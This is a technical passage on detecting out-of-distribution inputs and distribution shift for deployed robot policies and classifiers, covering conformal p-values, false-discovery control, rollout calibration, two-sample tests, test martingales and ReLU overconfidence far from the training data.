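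The method beat earlier ones across standard benchmarks, most clearly on logs of mediocre behaviour. These benchmarks measure returns, which also depend on the rest of the algorithm, so the results don't establish how many unsupported actions the detector catches. A model trained on the log is also least reliable for the actions the detector flags, which weakens the prediction step. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more cautious and uses actions with low uncertainty to compute the training targets.

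### Unfamiliar states at deployment

Training evaluates the Q-function only in logged states, because every s′ in a backup comes from the log. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues point out that at deployment, however, the policy may reach states that β never visited.

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance depended mostly on how accurate the policy's actions were in the states it reached during testing, and suggests that this accuracy often limits performance more than errors in the Q-values do. Current methods may already learn nearly the best policy for the states in the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy to steer from unfamiliar states back to familiar ones of high value, and reports that the policy copes better with disturbances. This training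 also suppressed unsupported actions, so the problems of unfamiliar states and unsupported actions are related.

An alarm for actions will not detect this failure by itself. The probability of a state-action pair factors into two parts, which gives the score

−log p(s, a) = −log p(s) − log β(a|s).

At the glass door the first term is ordinary and the second is large. In the snowy courtyard the first term can be large and the second small. A model of the drivers' behaviour trained without snow may well give "forward" a probability of 0.97, as the policy does, so the second term is only 0.03. The engineers therefore need to score both the state and the action, and should calibrate the two scores separately so that ordinary variation in the camera images doesn't hide an unsupported action.

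## Setting the alarm threshold with conformal p-values

The delivery robot may now need separate novelty scores for its camera images, transitions and proposed actions, all on unrelated scales. A conformal p-value puts any score on a common scale from 0 to 1 by ranking it among the scores of a calibration set. It also lets engineers choose a false-alarm rate directly, whereas in the first example they set the threshold to 4.5 only because no calibration image had scored above 4.

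### Ranking a score

Suppose the calibration set contains n inputs. The p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1).

If only two of 99 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, the new image's p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. A low p-value means an unfamiliar input. Engineers who accept false alarms on 5% of ordinary images raise an alarm when p ≤ 0.05, which happens when the new image's score exceeds the fifth-highest calibration score.

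A p-value of 0.03 means that about 3% of in-distribution images would score at least as high as this one, not that the image has a 3% chance of being in-distribution.

The method relies on exchangeability, which holds when every ordering of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the new image is ordinary too, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so the p-value is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. For any limit t,

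P(p(x) ≤ t) ≤ t.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) analyses this guarantee. It makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how the detector computes them, but it requires the calibration frames to be exchangeable with new in-distribution frames. Images used to train the detector don't meet this requirement because they tend to score too low. Ninety-nine consecutive frames from one corridor are also not exchangeable with a frame from tomorrow's route. Taking one frame from each of 99 separate trips comes much closer.

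With n calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.01 when n = 99. An image that scores slightly above the calibration maximum and one that scores a thousand times higher both get 0.01. A detector with 99 calibration images and a false-alarm target of 0.5% would therefore never raise an alarm.

### The false-alarm rate of one calibration set

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected, but they collect only one. If its scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for as long as they use it. For continuous scores, the false-alarm rate across calibration sets follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where α is the target rate and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

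With n = 99 and α = 5%, the false-alarm rate across calibration sets follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%, and one in 40 gives a rate above 10%.

A calibration-conditional guarantee limits how often this happens by requiring the false-alarm rate to stay within the target with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. For a single target fixed in advance, engineers can get this guarantee with a stricter p-value limit. The table gives the limits that keep the rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

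| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation of the rate at p ≤ 0.05 | Stricter limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 points | 0.02 |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 0.041 |
| 9,999 | 0.2 points | 0.047 |

Lower target false-alarm rates need more calibration data, because the relative spread of the actual rate is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration inputs and α is the target rate. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration inputs, a 1% target can still produce a rate above 1.5%.

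The guarantee for the limits in the table doesn't apply if engineers choose a target after looking at the scores. For that case, Bates and colleagues raise every p-value enough that the guarantee holds for all limits at once. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10%, one version of their adjustment raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046 and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. A standard bound would add about 0.04 to every p-value, which would make the smallest ones useless.

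### Many inputs and false discoveries

Suppose the delivery robot uploads 1,000 images every night, 10 of them OOD, and a person reviews the ones that trigger alarms. Raising an alarm whenever p ≤ 0.05 produces about 50 false alarms, so even if the detector finds all 10 OOD images, five out of six alarms are false. The reviewer would rather control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false.

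The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it at a level α in three steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₘ₎.
2. Find the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m.
3. Raise an alarm for the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

If five inputs have p-values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.06, 0.30 and 0.60 and α = 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value is the largest that meets its limit, so the procedure raises alarms for the first three inputs. This includes the second input, even though its p-value of 0.05 is above its own limit of 0.04.

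If only one of the 1,000 images stands out, its p-value has to be at most 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001, so the engineers need at least 9,999 calibration images to detect it. If ten images all score above the whole calibration set, the limit for k = 10 is 0.001, and 999 calibration images are enough. The engineers also need all the p-values before they can apply the procedure, so it suits a nightly review better than a live alarm.

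The p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If the calibration scores are low by chance, every new image gets a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that the correlation between the p-values of any two ordinary inputs is 1/(n + 2). That is about 0.01 for n = 99, but the effect accumulates over many inputs.

Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of many p-values to test whether a whole batch is ordinary, fails for this reason. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a true rate of 20.5% when both sets are large. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 72%.

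Benjamini–Hochberg still works because the dependence is positive, meaning that the p-values of ordinary inputs tend to rise and fall together, and the procedure tolerates this. However, it again controls the false discovery rate only on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues compared ordinary and calibration-conditional p-values on standard datasets in which 10% of the test inputs were outliers, using an isolation forest as the score and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The table gives the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate over repeated splits of the data, and the average detection rate.

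| Dataset | False discovery rate, ordinary | Detection rate, ordinary | False discovery rate, conditional | Detection rate, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle readings | 23% | 98% | 20% | 98% |
| Credit card fraud | 23% | 68% | 20% | 61% |
| Handwritten digits | 27% | 42% | 17% | 10% |
| Mammography | 29% | 18% | 17% | 6% |

The stronger guarantee removes almost no detections when outliers are easy to detect, but on the digits it removes three-quarters of the detections. A reviewer who can tolerate an occasional month with many false alarms might reasonably prefer the ordinary p-values in the digits case.

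### The rollout as the calibrated unit

A policy makes many decisions per task. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Real steps are correlated, so alarms cluster and the chance is lower, but it can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone.

Engineers can avoid the problem by treating a whole rollout as one data point. Steps within a rollout are not exchangeable with one another, but whole rollouts of the same task under the same conditions can be. The simplest method records the highest score of each of M calibration rollouts,

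S_i = max_t s_i(t),

and sets the threshold at the ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest of these maxima, where δ is now the target rate per rollout and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A new rollout from the same distribution then has a probability of at most δ of raising any false alarm, whatever the correlation between its steps.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, with 19 successful rollouts per task and a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The rank is ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. Nineteen is the minimum number of rollouts for this target, because with 18 the rank would still be 19 and no finite threshold could guarantee that target. Even with 19, the false-alarm rate varies widely between calibration sets. It follows a Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has a standard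 deviation of 4.8 percentage points, and it exceeds 10% for about one set in seven.

Some monitors pool the scores of individual frames instead. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) scores how much a robot policy's newest plan differs from its previous one, and sets the threshold using all the frames from ten successful rollouts. Cutting the per-frame false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% raised balanced accuracy from 0.51 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed rollouts that raise an alarm and the share of successful ones that don't, so a detector that always raises an alarm gets 0.5.

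With a per-frame false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of successful rollouts on the real robot raised an alarm, so a pooled threshold can work well. But the per-frame rate does not bound the share of successful rollouts that raise an alarm. If ten rollouts have 600 frames each, the threshold lies near the sixth-highest of 6,000 scores, and the top six scores could all come from one awkward moment. Choosing the per-frame rate by balanced accuracy also requires failed rollouts, which the method otherwise doesn't need.

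If two detectors each have a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per rollout, an alarm that requires both scores to exceed their thresholds at the same step also has a rate of at most 5%. If either score can trigger the alarm, the rate can reach 10%. Calibrating each score at 2.5% keeps the combined rate to at most 5%, but takes at least 39 calibration rollouts instead of 19.

A patrol robot that never finishes its task has no rollout to calibrate, and needs a test designed for an unending stream.

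### Thresholds that change with time

A constant threshold has to allow for the highest scores in a normal rollout, so it can miss faults when scores are normally lower. Suppose a spacecraft's novelty score is normally about 1 during descent and 4 at touchdown, and the threshold is 5. A fault that triples the score during descent raises it to about 3, which is too low to trigger an alarm.

A conformal band sets a threshold for each time step but keeps the guarantee for the whole rollout. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, describe a version for robots, which takes four steps:

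1. Split the calibration rollouts into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the average score μ(t) at each step and choose a scale w(t), such as the usual spread of the scores at that step.
3. For each rollout in the second group, compute the largest scaled deviation, R_i = max_t |s_i(t) − μ(t)| / w(t).
4. Apply the rank rule to the R_i to get a number k, and set the threshold at τ(t) = μ(t) + k·w(t).

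If w is 0.2 during descent and 0.4 at touchdown, and k is 3, the thresholds are 1.6 and 5.2. The band detects the fault during descent but is slightly less sensitive than the constant threshold at touchdown. Taking the maximum in the third step makes the guarantee cover all time steps together. Without it, each time step would have its own false-alarm rate, and the rates would add up as before.

Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold on five manipulation tasks. Their detector raises an alarm when a score for the observations and a score for the policy's uncertainty about its actions are both too high. They averaged the results over targets from 1% to 10%.

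| Threshold | Successful rollouts with an alarm | Failed rollouts with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, from rollout maxima | 13% | 59% |
| Conformal band | 16% | 72% |
| Separate limit for each step | 35% | 91% |

The separate limits detect the most failures, but they have no per-rollout guarantee and raise an alarm on more than a third of successful rollouts. The false-alarm rates of the other two thresholds also exceed the 10% target. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the test rollouts, about 70% of which had deliberately altered conditions, such as blocks of a different size. The guarantee doesn't cover successful rollouts under altered conditions.

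The two physical tasks also had too few calibration rollouts for most of the target false-alarm rates. Each had ten, which cannot support a target below 1/11, or about 9%, and the minimum is higher still for a band that ranks only some of them. Römer and colleagues also calibrated on the same rollouts they used to train the observation score, which tends to make the threshold too low. They suggest that separate and larger calibration sets might help.

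A band isn't always better than a constant threshold. With the surgical robot's wrist camera, the constant threshold detected 95.6% of failures with false alarms on 2.5% of successful rollouts, while the band detected 87.5% with no false alarms. Like ACTI's adjustment for the time step, a band needs step t to mean roughly the same thing in every rollout, so it wouldn't suit the delivery robot.

### Detection and correct action

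The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure detection, because calibration can't fix a score that doesn't respond to a fault. A detector that assigns every input a random number satisfies the guarantee, but at a 5% target it detects only 5% of OOD inputs. Huang and colleagues calibrated scores from the wrist camera and a fixed camera in the same way, and both produced few false alarms on 80 successful rollouts. The fixed camera's score detected only 46.2% of the 320 failures, less than half the wrist camera's rate.

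The absence of an alarm also doesn't mean that the policy is acting correctly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rollouts fail and the detector raises an alarm on 5% of successful rollouts. If it detects 46% of failures, 909 rollouts raise no alarm and 54 of them fail, so the failure rate without an alarm is about 6%, compared with 10% overall. If it detects 96%, the failure rate without an alarm is about 0.5%. The false-alarm guarantee is the same in both cases, and estimating the detection rate requires data from failed rollouts.

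The robot studies use only successful rollouts for calibration, so their bound applies to successful rollouts. If engineers also include failed rollouts from familiar conditions, those with high scores will raise the threshold, and the detector may then accept similar failures later.

### Reweighting after a shift

If ordinary conditions drift after calibration, the false-alarm guarantee fails too. Suppose the scores of ordinary images are Gaussian and the engineers set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. If winter light raises the average score by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 12.6%, and a shift of a full standard deviation raises it to 26%. Retraining the policy can have the same effect, because it changes the features and the states that the robot visits. The safest response is to collect a new calibration set.

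A weighted p-value can sometimes reuse the old one. If only the mix of ordinary inputs has changed, each input gets a weight w(x), the ratio of its probability now to its probability during calibration. The formula becomes

p(x) = (w(x) + Σ w(x_i) over calibration inputs with s(x_i) ≥ s(x)) / (w(x) + Σ w(x_i) over all calibration inputs).

Suppose 90 of the 99 calibration images show daylight and 9 show dusk, but in winter half of the ordinary images show dusk. Each dusk image then has a weight of 0.5/(9/99) = 5.5, and each daylight image has a weight of 0.5/(90/99) = 0.55. If three calibration images, all showing dusk, match or exceed the score of a new dusk image, its unweighted p-value is 4/100 = 0.04, which triggers an alarm at a 5% target. Its weighted p-value is 22/104.5 ≈ 0.21, which does not trigger an alarm.

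Reweighting cannot make up for a lack of dusk images in the calibration set, however. The lowest weighted p-value any dusk image can get here is 5.5/104.5 ≈ 0.053, so at a 5% target the detector would never raise an alarm at dusk. If there were no dusk images at all, no weights could correct the calibration set.

Engineers who estimate the weights from recent unlabelled images may include inputs that the detector should catch. If the robot has spent a week crossing the snowy courtyard, snow will look like a common winter condition, and its high weight will suppress the alarm. Engineers therefore have to decide which recent images count as ordinary before they estimate the weights.

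## Testing batches and streams for distribution shift

A threshold on single inputs can miss a change that affects every input slightly. Suppose the office replaces its lamps, and the novelty scores of the delivery robot's corridor images rise by 0.2 standard deviations on average. If the scores are Gaussian, a random image taken under the new lamps outscores a random old one with probability Φ(0.2/√2), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function, so the AUROC is about 0.56. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags only 7% of the new images.

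Averaging many scores reveals the change. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages of 400 old and 400 new images has a standard deviation of √(2/400) ≈ 0.071, so a shift of 0.2 is 2.8 standard deviations. A test at the 5% level, which raises an alarm beyond 1.96 standard deviations, detects this shift about 80% of the time. Detecting a shift half as large at the same rate takes four times as many images of each kind. Engineers can collect old images in advance, and with 4,000 of them, about 210 new images are enough to detect the 0.2 shift 80% of the time.

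### Reducing, testing and correcting

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The typicality test for batches compares only average likelihoods, while two-sample tests can respond to other differences too. They lose power when each input has thousands of values, so engineers usually work in three steps:

1. Reduce each input to a few numbers, such as the policy's softmax outputs.
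2. Test whether these numbers are distributed differently in the calibration set and in recent inputs.
3. Correct for the number of tests. With K tests, the Bonferroni correction raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is at most α/K, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one number at a time. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

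Z = max_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|,

where F_p(z) and F_q(z) are the shares of old and new values that are at most z. Suppose the robot's probability for "forward" is at most 0.9 on 30% of 100 calibration images and on 55% of 100 recent ones, and the gap is nowhere larger. Then Z = 0.25. For a single test at the 5% level, the limit is about 0.19. The robot has four outputs, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the level to 1.25% and raises the limit to about 0.23. The test still raises an alarm.

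Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all of an input's numbers together. The offline method BEAR uses it to compare sets of actions, but here its kernel, the function that measures similarity, compares inputs. If the average similarity is 0.60 among old images, 0.70 among new ones and 0.55 between the groups, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. Engineers use a permutation test to judge whether 0.20 is large. They pool the images, split them randomly into two groups and recompute MMD², repeating this many times. If 30 of 999 random splits give at least 0.20, the p-value is 31/1,000, or 0.031.

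A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier on half the data to tell old inputs from new ones, then measures its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the classifier does no better than chance on average. On 100 held-out images, half of them new, it must label at least 59 correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

### Failing Loudly

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 under ten simulated shifts, including noise, rotated and translated images, missing examples of one class, and adversarial changes to pixels. The shifts affected 10%, 50% or all of the images concerned, and the tests used samples of 10 to 10,000 images. The table shows how often four of the combinations detected a shift at the 5% level, averaged over all the shifts.

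| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Softmax outputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

A test on the softmax outputs of an ordinary classifier did best overall, even though the theory behind it covers only changes in the proportions of the classes. An engineer can therefore add this test to an existing network without training anything. Its performance varied widely between shifts. Batches containing only zeros, some of them also rotated or moved, triggered the test every time with 20 or more images. Faint noise triggered it in only 10% of cases, even with 10,000 images.

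Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that many different inputs share the same softmax output, so a test on the outputs cannot detect a shift that leaves the output distribution unchanged. They expected such shifts to be rare unless an adversary causes them, but a policy with only four outputs may well produce the same distribution of outputs on ice as on polished tiles, and then the test cannot detect the change however many images it uses.

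A kernel can also be trained to emphasise the differences that matter. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) apply a Gaussian kernel to features extracted by a neural network. They train the network on half of the data to maximise MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximises the test's power, and run the permutation test on the other half. Testing on the training half would invalidate the p-value, because the kernel would be fitted to accidental differences between the two samples.

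Liu, Xu and colleagues tried an MMD test with a learned kernel on CIFAR-10.1, a collection that other researchers had built to imitate CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. With about 1,000 images from each collection for training and another 1,000 for testing, the learned kernel detected a difference in 74% of trials, compared with 32% for a tuned Gaussian kernel on pixels and 45% for a test on classifier accuracy. They also show that a test on classifier accuracy is equivalent to an MMD test with a crude kernel, which uses only the sign of the classifier's output and ignores its confidence.

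### Significant but harmless shifts

With enough data, a two-sample test will detect differences that don't affect the policy. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, the test detected a shift (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which did no harm. In another experiment, a classifier was trained on photographs of objects taken from one side and then given photographs taken from the other. The two-sample test detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that such alarms lead to unnecessary retraining.

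If someone can label a few inputs, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the ones that the classifier two-sample test most confidently assigns to the new distribution, then checking the network's answers against those labels. This required labelling 0.1% to 1% of the sample.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for harm directly. The risk R is the model's average loss, such as the share of deliveries on which the robot needed human help. The null hypothesis allows any shift that keeps the risk within a tolerance ε:

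R_deployment ≤ R_test + ε.

The engineers compute an upper confidence bound on the test risk, R_test, from held-out data and update a lower confidence bound on the deployment risk, R_deployment, as outcomes arrive. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance ε. In one simulation with 1,000 held-out cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured test risk. With ε set to 5 points, the lower bound had to rise about 7.5 points above the measured test risk to trigger an alarm.

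Podkopaev and Ramdas used the method to test a digit classifier on several kinds of image corruption, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only the corruption that moved and distorted the digit was consistently harmful, although people would probably find it the mildest change. Judging by eye which shifts matter is therefore unreliable.

If the risk may drift, the test tracks its average since deployment, which can hide a late change. Suppose the robot fails on 2% of its first 10,000 deliveries and on 20% afterwards. The average doesn't pass 7% until about 3,850 deliveries after the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method's expected delay gets shorter as the shift gets more harmful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring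 of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a similar null hypothesis about the running risk.

### Testing for harm without labels

Labels for new inputs often arrive late or never. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) instead tests whether the training data determines the right answers on those inputs. It trains further classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data and disagree with it on a small batch of new inputs. Disagreement is easy to learn only where the training data doesn't determine the right answer.

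The Detectron, a method from Ginsberg and colleagues, trains classifiers to disagree with the original model on a batch while still classifying the training data correctly. Disagreement is weighted so that disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than classifying one training example correctly. To set the detection threshold, Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure 100 times on batches of ordinary data. The table gives detection rates for batches of 10 and 50 inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its Detectron results are for the version that compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions.

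| Test | CIFAR-10.1 (10 / 50) | Tissue slides from other hospitals (10 / 50) | Heart patients elsewhere (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |
| Softmax outputs | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% |
| Learned kernel | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% | 9% / 27% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |

The learned kernel did no better than chance with 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, probably because it needs far more training data. All three shifts reduced the classifier's accuracy, so these results show that the Detectron finds harmful shifts quickly, but not that it ignores harmless ones. For a policy, it could also mistake ambiguity for harm. At the junction where left and right are equally good, a network can easily learn to disagree with the policy, so a week with more such junctions than usual might trigger an alarm.

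The Detectron has to train new classifiers for every batch, which few robots could do on board. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid this by learning a probability distribution over the logits of each input. Their monitor, D3M, draws many alternative sets of predictions for a batch, compares each set with the network's normal predictions and records the highest rate of disagreement. It raises an alarm if that rate exceeds a high percentile of the rates for batches of ordinary data. On the robot, it runs only forward passes and needs no training data.

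Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and tolerates harmless ones under certain assumptions about the shift and the true labels. The randomness enters only at the last layer, so D3M can't respond to a difference that the features don't preserve, such as the one between dogs and cats in the network trained on three classes.

Another approach is to estimate the deployed model's errors. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict these errors and monitor its predictions instead of the true losses. A shift can make this error predictor inaccurate too, as it can ReAP's failure predictor. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates current performance and how much performance each possible repair would recover, since input drift alone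 doesn't identify the cause.

Without labels or outcomes, none of these methods can detect a change in the right answer if the inputs stay the same. For example, a monitor that has only camera images can't detect ice on a car's brakes.

### Monitoring without a fixed end

False alarms add up over repeated tests as they do over the steps of a rollout. Testing fresh data every day at the 5% level gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Retesting all the data so far after every new input also raises the false alarm rate. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary confidence bound with a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when they checked it once, but soon exceeded it when they checked it repeatedly as the data grew.

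A Bonferroni correction can cover an endless series of checks by giving the i-th check a level of 6α/(π²i²), because these levels add up to α. With α = 5%, the first check has a level of 3% and the tenth only 0.03%. The correction doesn't account for successive checks sharing most of their data, so it loses more power than necessary.

A test martingale turns the problem into a betting game. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the data is unchanged. After each input it computes a conformal p-value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, and multiplies its money by

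h(p) = 1.5 − p.

A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the money by 1.4, and one of 0.9 by 0.6. The average factor is 1 if nothing has changed, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the probability of a big win at any time:

P(the money ever reaches c times the initial stake) ≤ 1/c.

With an alarm threshold of c = 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the engineers check. If the lamps change at the start and raise the scores by 0.2 standard deviations, this bet takes a little over 200 images on average to reach 20.

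The monitor takes longer to detect a shift that comes late, because bets on a fair game slowly lose money in a typical run. After 1,000 ordinary images it would have about 10⁻²⁰ units left, and if the lamps changed then, it would need more than 3,000 further images to recover. Some practical versions therefore leave part of the money unbet. Others reset the evidence, as CUSUM does, and guarantee only a minimum average time between false alarms. If that minimum is 20,000 inputs, a robot that processes ten images a second could have a false alarm every 33 minutes on average.

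A standard martingale also responds to harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted p-values so that the monitor can adapt to a new mix of inputs. One martingale monitors only the inputs. When it grows large, a classifier starts learning to distinguish old inputs from recent ones, and its output provides the weights. A second martingale uses weighted p-values of the model's errors and raises an alarm if the weights don't account for those errors. If only the second martingale grows, the correct answers for the same inputs have probably changed. If both grow, the new inputs are probably too different for reweighting to work.

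In a test on medical expenditure data, the inputs changed after 500 cases in a way that did not make the predictions less reliable. The standard martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH's weighted martingale did not. On CIFAR-10, the weighted martingale tolerated slightly brighter images and raised an alarm when most were much brighter. When the right answers changed, it needed 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm on three datasets, compared with 537 to 803 for the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas with the same 1% limit on false alarms. However, the martingale can respond to any change that the weights fail to explain, while their test requires evidence that the risk has risen. WATCH also needs the true answers.

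### Batches and streams from an agent

Most of these guarantees assume independent samples, but successive states in a rollout are not independent. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated time steps as an open question. Suppose the scores of frames k steps apart have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ. The average of 400 consecutive frames is then as precise as the average of 21 independent ones. A test that compares two such runs as if their frames were independent raises a false alarm about 65% of the time when its nominal rate is 5%. A permutation test that shuffles individual frames fails too, because it puts frames from the same rollout in both groups, which makes the random splits too similar.

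Martingales have the same weakness. Prinster and colleagues corrected their main theorem to add the condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. A robot's next camera frame depends mostly on the latest one, so a stream of frames violates this condition. Prinster and colleagues name extensions to AI agents as future work.

The simplest remedy, as with conformal thresholds, is to treat each rollout as one sample and to shuffle whole rollouts in a permutation test. Collecting enough samples then takes longer. A robot that makes 50 deliveries a day needs eight days to produce 400 rollouts, though a fleet can pool its data. Changes to the policy can also trigger the test. An update that teaches the robot a shorter route changes the distribution of its images, so a two-sample test may detect a shift even though the building is the same and the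 policy has improved.

A batch test cannot stop an agent's first bad action. Even if 400 frames were enough for the test, a robot making ten decisions a second would act for 40 seconds before the test could run. A batch test can also miss rare events. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the softmax test with 100 images detected 64% of the shifts that affected every image, but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. A single crossing of the snowy courtyard would barely change a week's averages. The engineers can use a batch alarm to decide when to collect new calibration data or take the robot out of service, but they need a score for individual frames or transitions to stop it at the edge of the snow.

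## Testing a detector far from the training data and under attack

A calibration set contains only ordinary inputs, so it doesn't show how a score behaves on inputs very far from them or on inputs altered to mislead the detector. Engineers have to test both cases separately.

### Confidence along a ray

Many networks use the ReLU, a function that returns positive inputs unchanged and 0 for all others. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network's confidence in its answer rises to nearly 100% as an input moves away from the data in nearly any direction.

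A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within a region each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The proof follows an input x as a factor α scales it up:

1. The ray αx eventually stays in one region. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it, and there are only finitely many to pass through.
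2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed.
3. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of each other class by a margin that grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax depends only on these margins, so the top probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes share the same v_k in a region. Hein and colleagues consider such sharing hardly imaginable for a normally trained network. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, because they are not piecewise linear, but this doesn't show that they behave better.

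Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, with logits 2x and 0 for a single sensor reading x. The probability of the first action is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. If every reading in training lay between −1 and 1, the policy is more confident at x = 5 than at any reading it was trained on.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Motor currents and distances have no such limit, and a software update that switches a distance sensor from metres to millimetres multiplies its readings by 1,000. The effect also occurs with images. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they clipped such images back to valid pixel values, the network still gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%.

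Radial basis function networks don't have this problem. Their logits are weighted sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points, so they go to zero far from the data. Hein and colleagues prove a bound on how close to uniform the action probabilities must then be. For example, if a policy has four actions, each bump has the form exp(−r²) at distance r, and the weights for any two actions differ by at most 10 summed over all the bumps, then every action has a probability between 0.24 and 0.26 once the input is about 2.4 from the nearest training point.

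### Which scores fail far away

The same linear picture shows what other novelty scores do along the ray.

| Score | Behaviour as α grows | Far inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ODIN | The gaps between logits grow without limit | Count as the most familiar |
| Maximum logit, energy | Follow the top logit, which may rise or fall | Depends on the direction |
| Mahalanobis | Grows with α² while the features keep changing | Trigger an alarm |
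| Relative Mahalanobis | Grows only in directions that separate the classes | Can pass |
| Nearest neighbour, vectors scaled to length 1 | Settles at a fixed value | Can pass |

ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature, which only delays the effect because the gaps between logits still grow. The maximum-logit score, which is the negative of the largest logit, can differ between policies with the same softmax probabilities. For example, a policy with logits (2x, 0) and one with logits (−x, −3x) both have a gap of 2x, so their softmax probabilities are the same. At x = 5, the first has a score of −10, which looks familiar, and the second has a score of 5, which looks unfamiliar.

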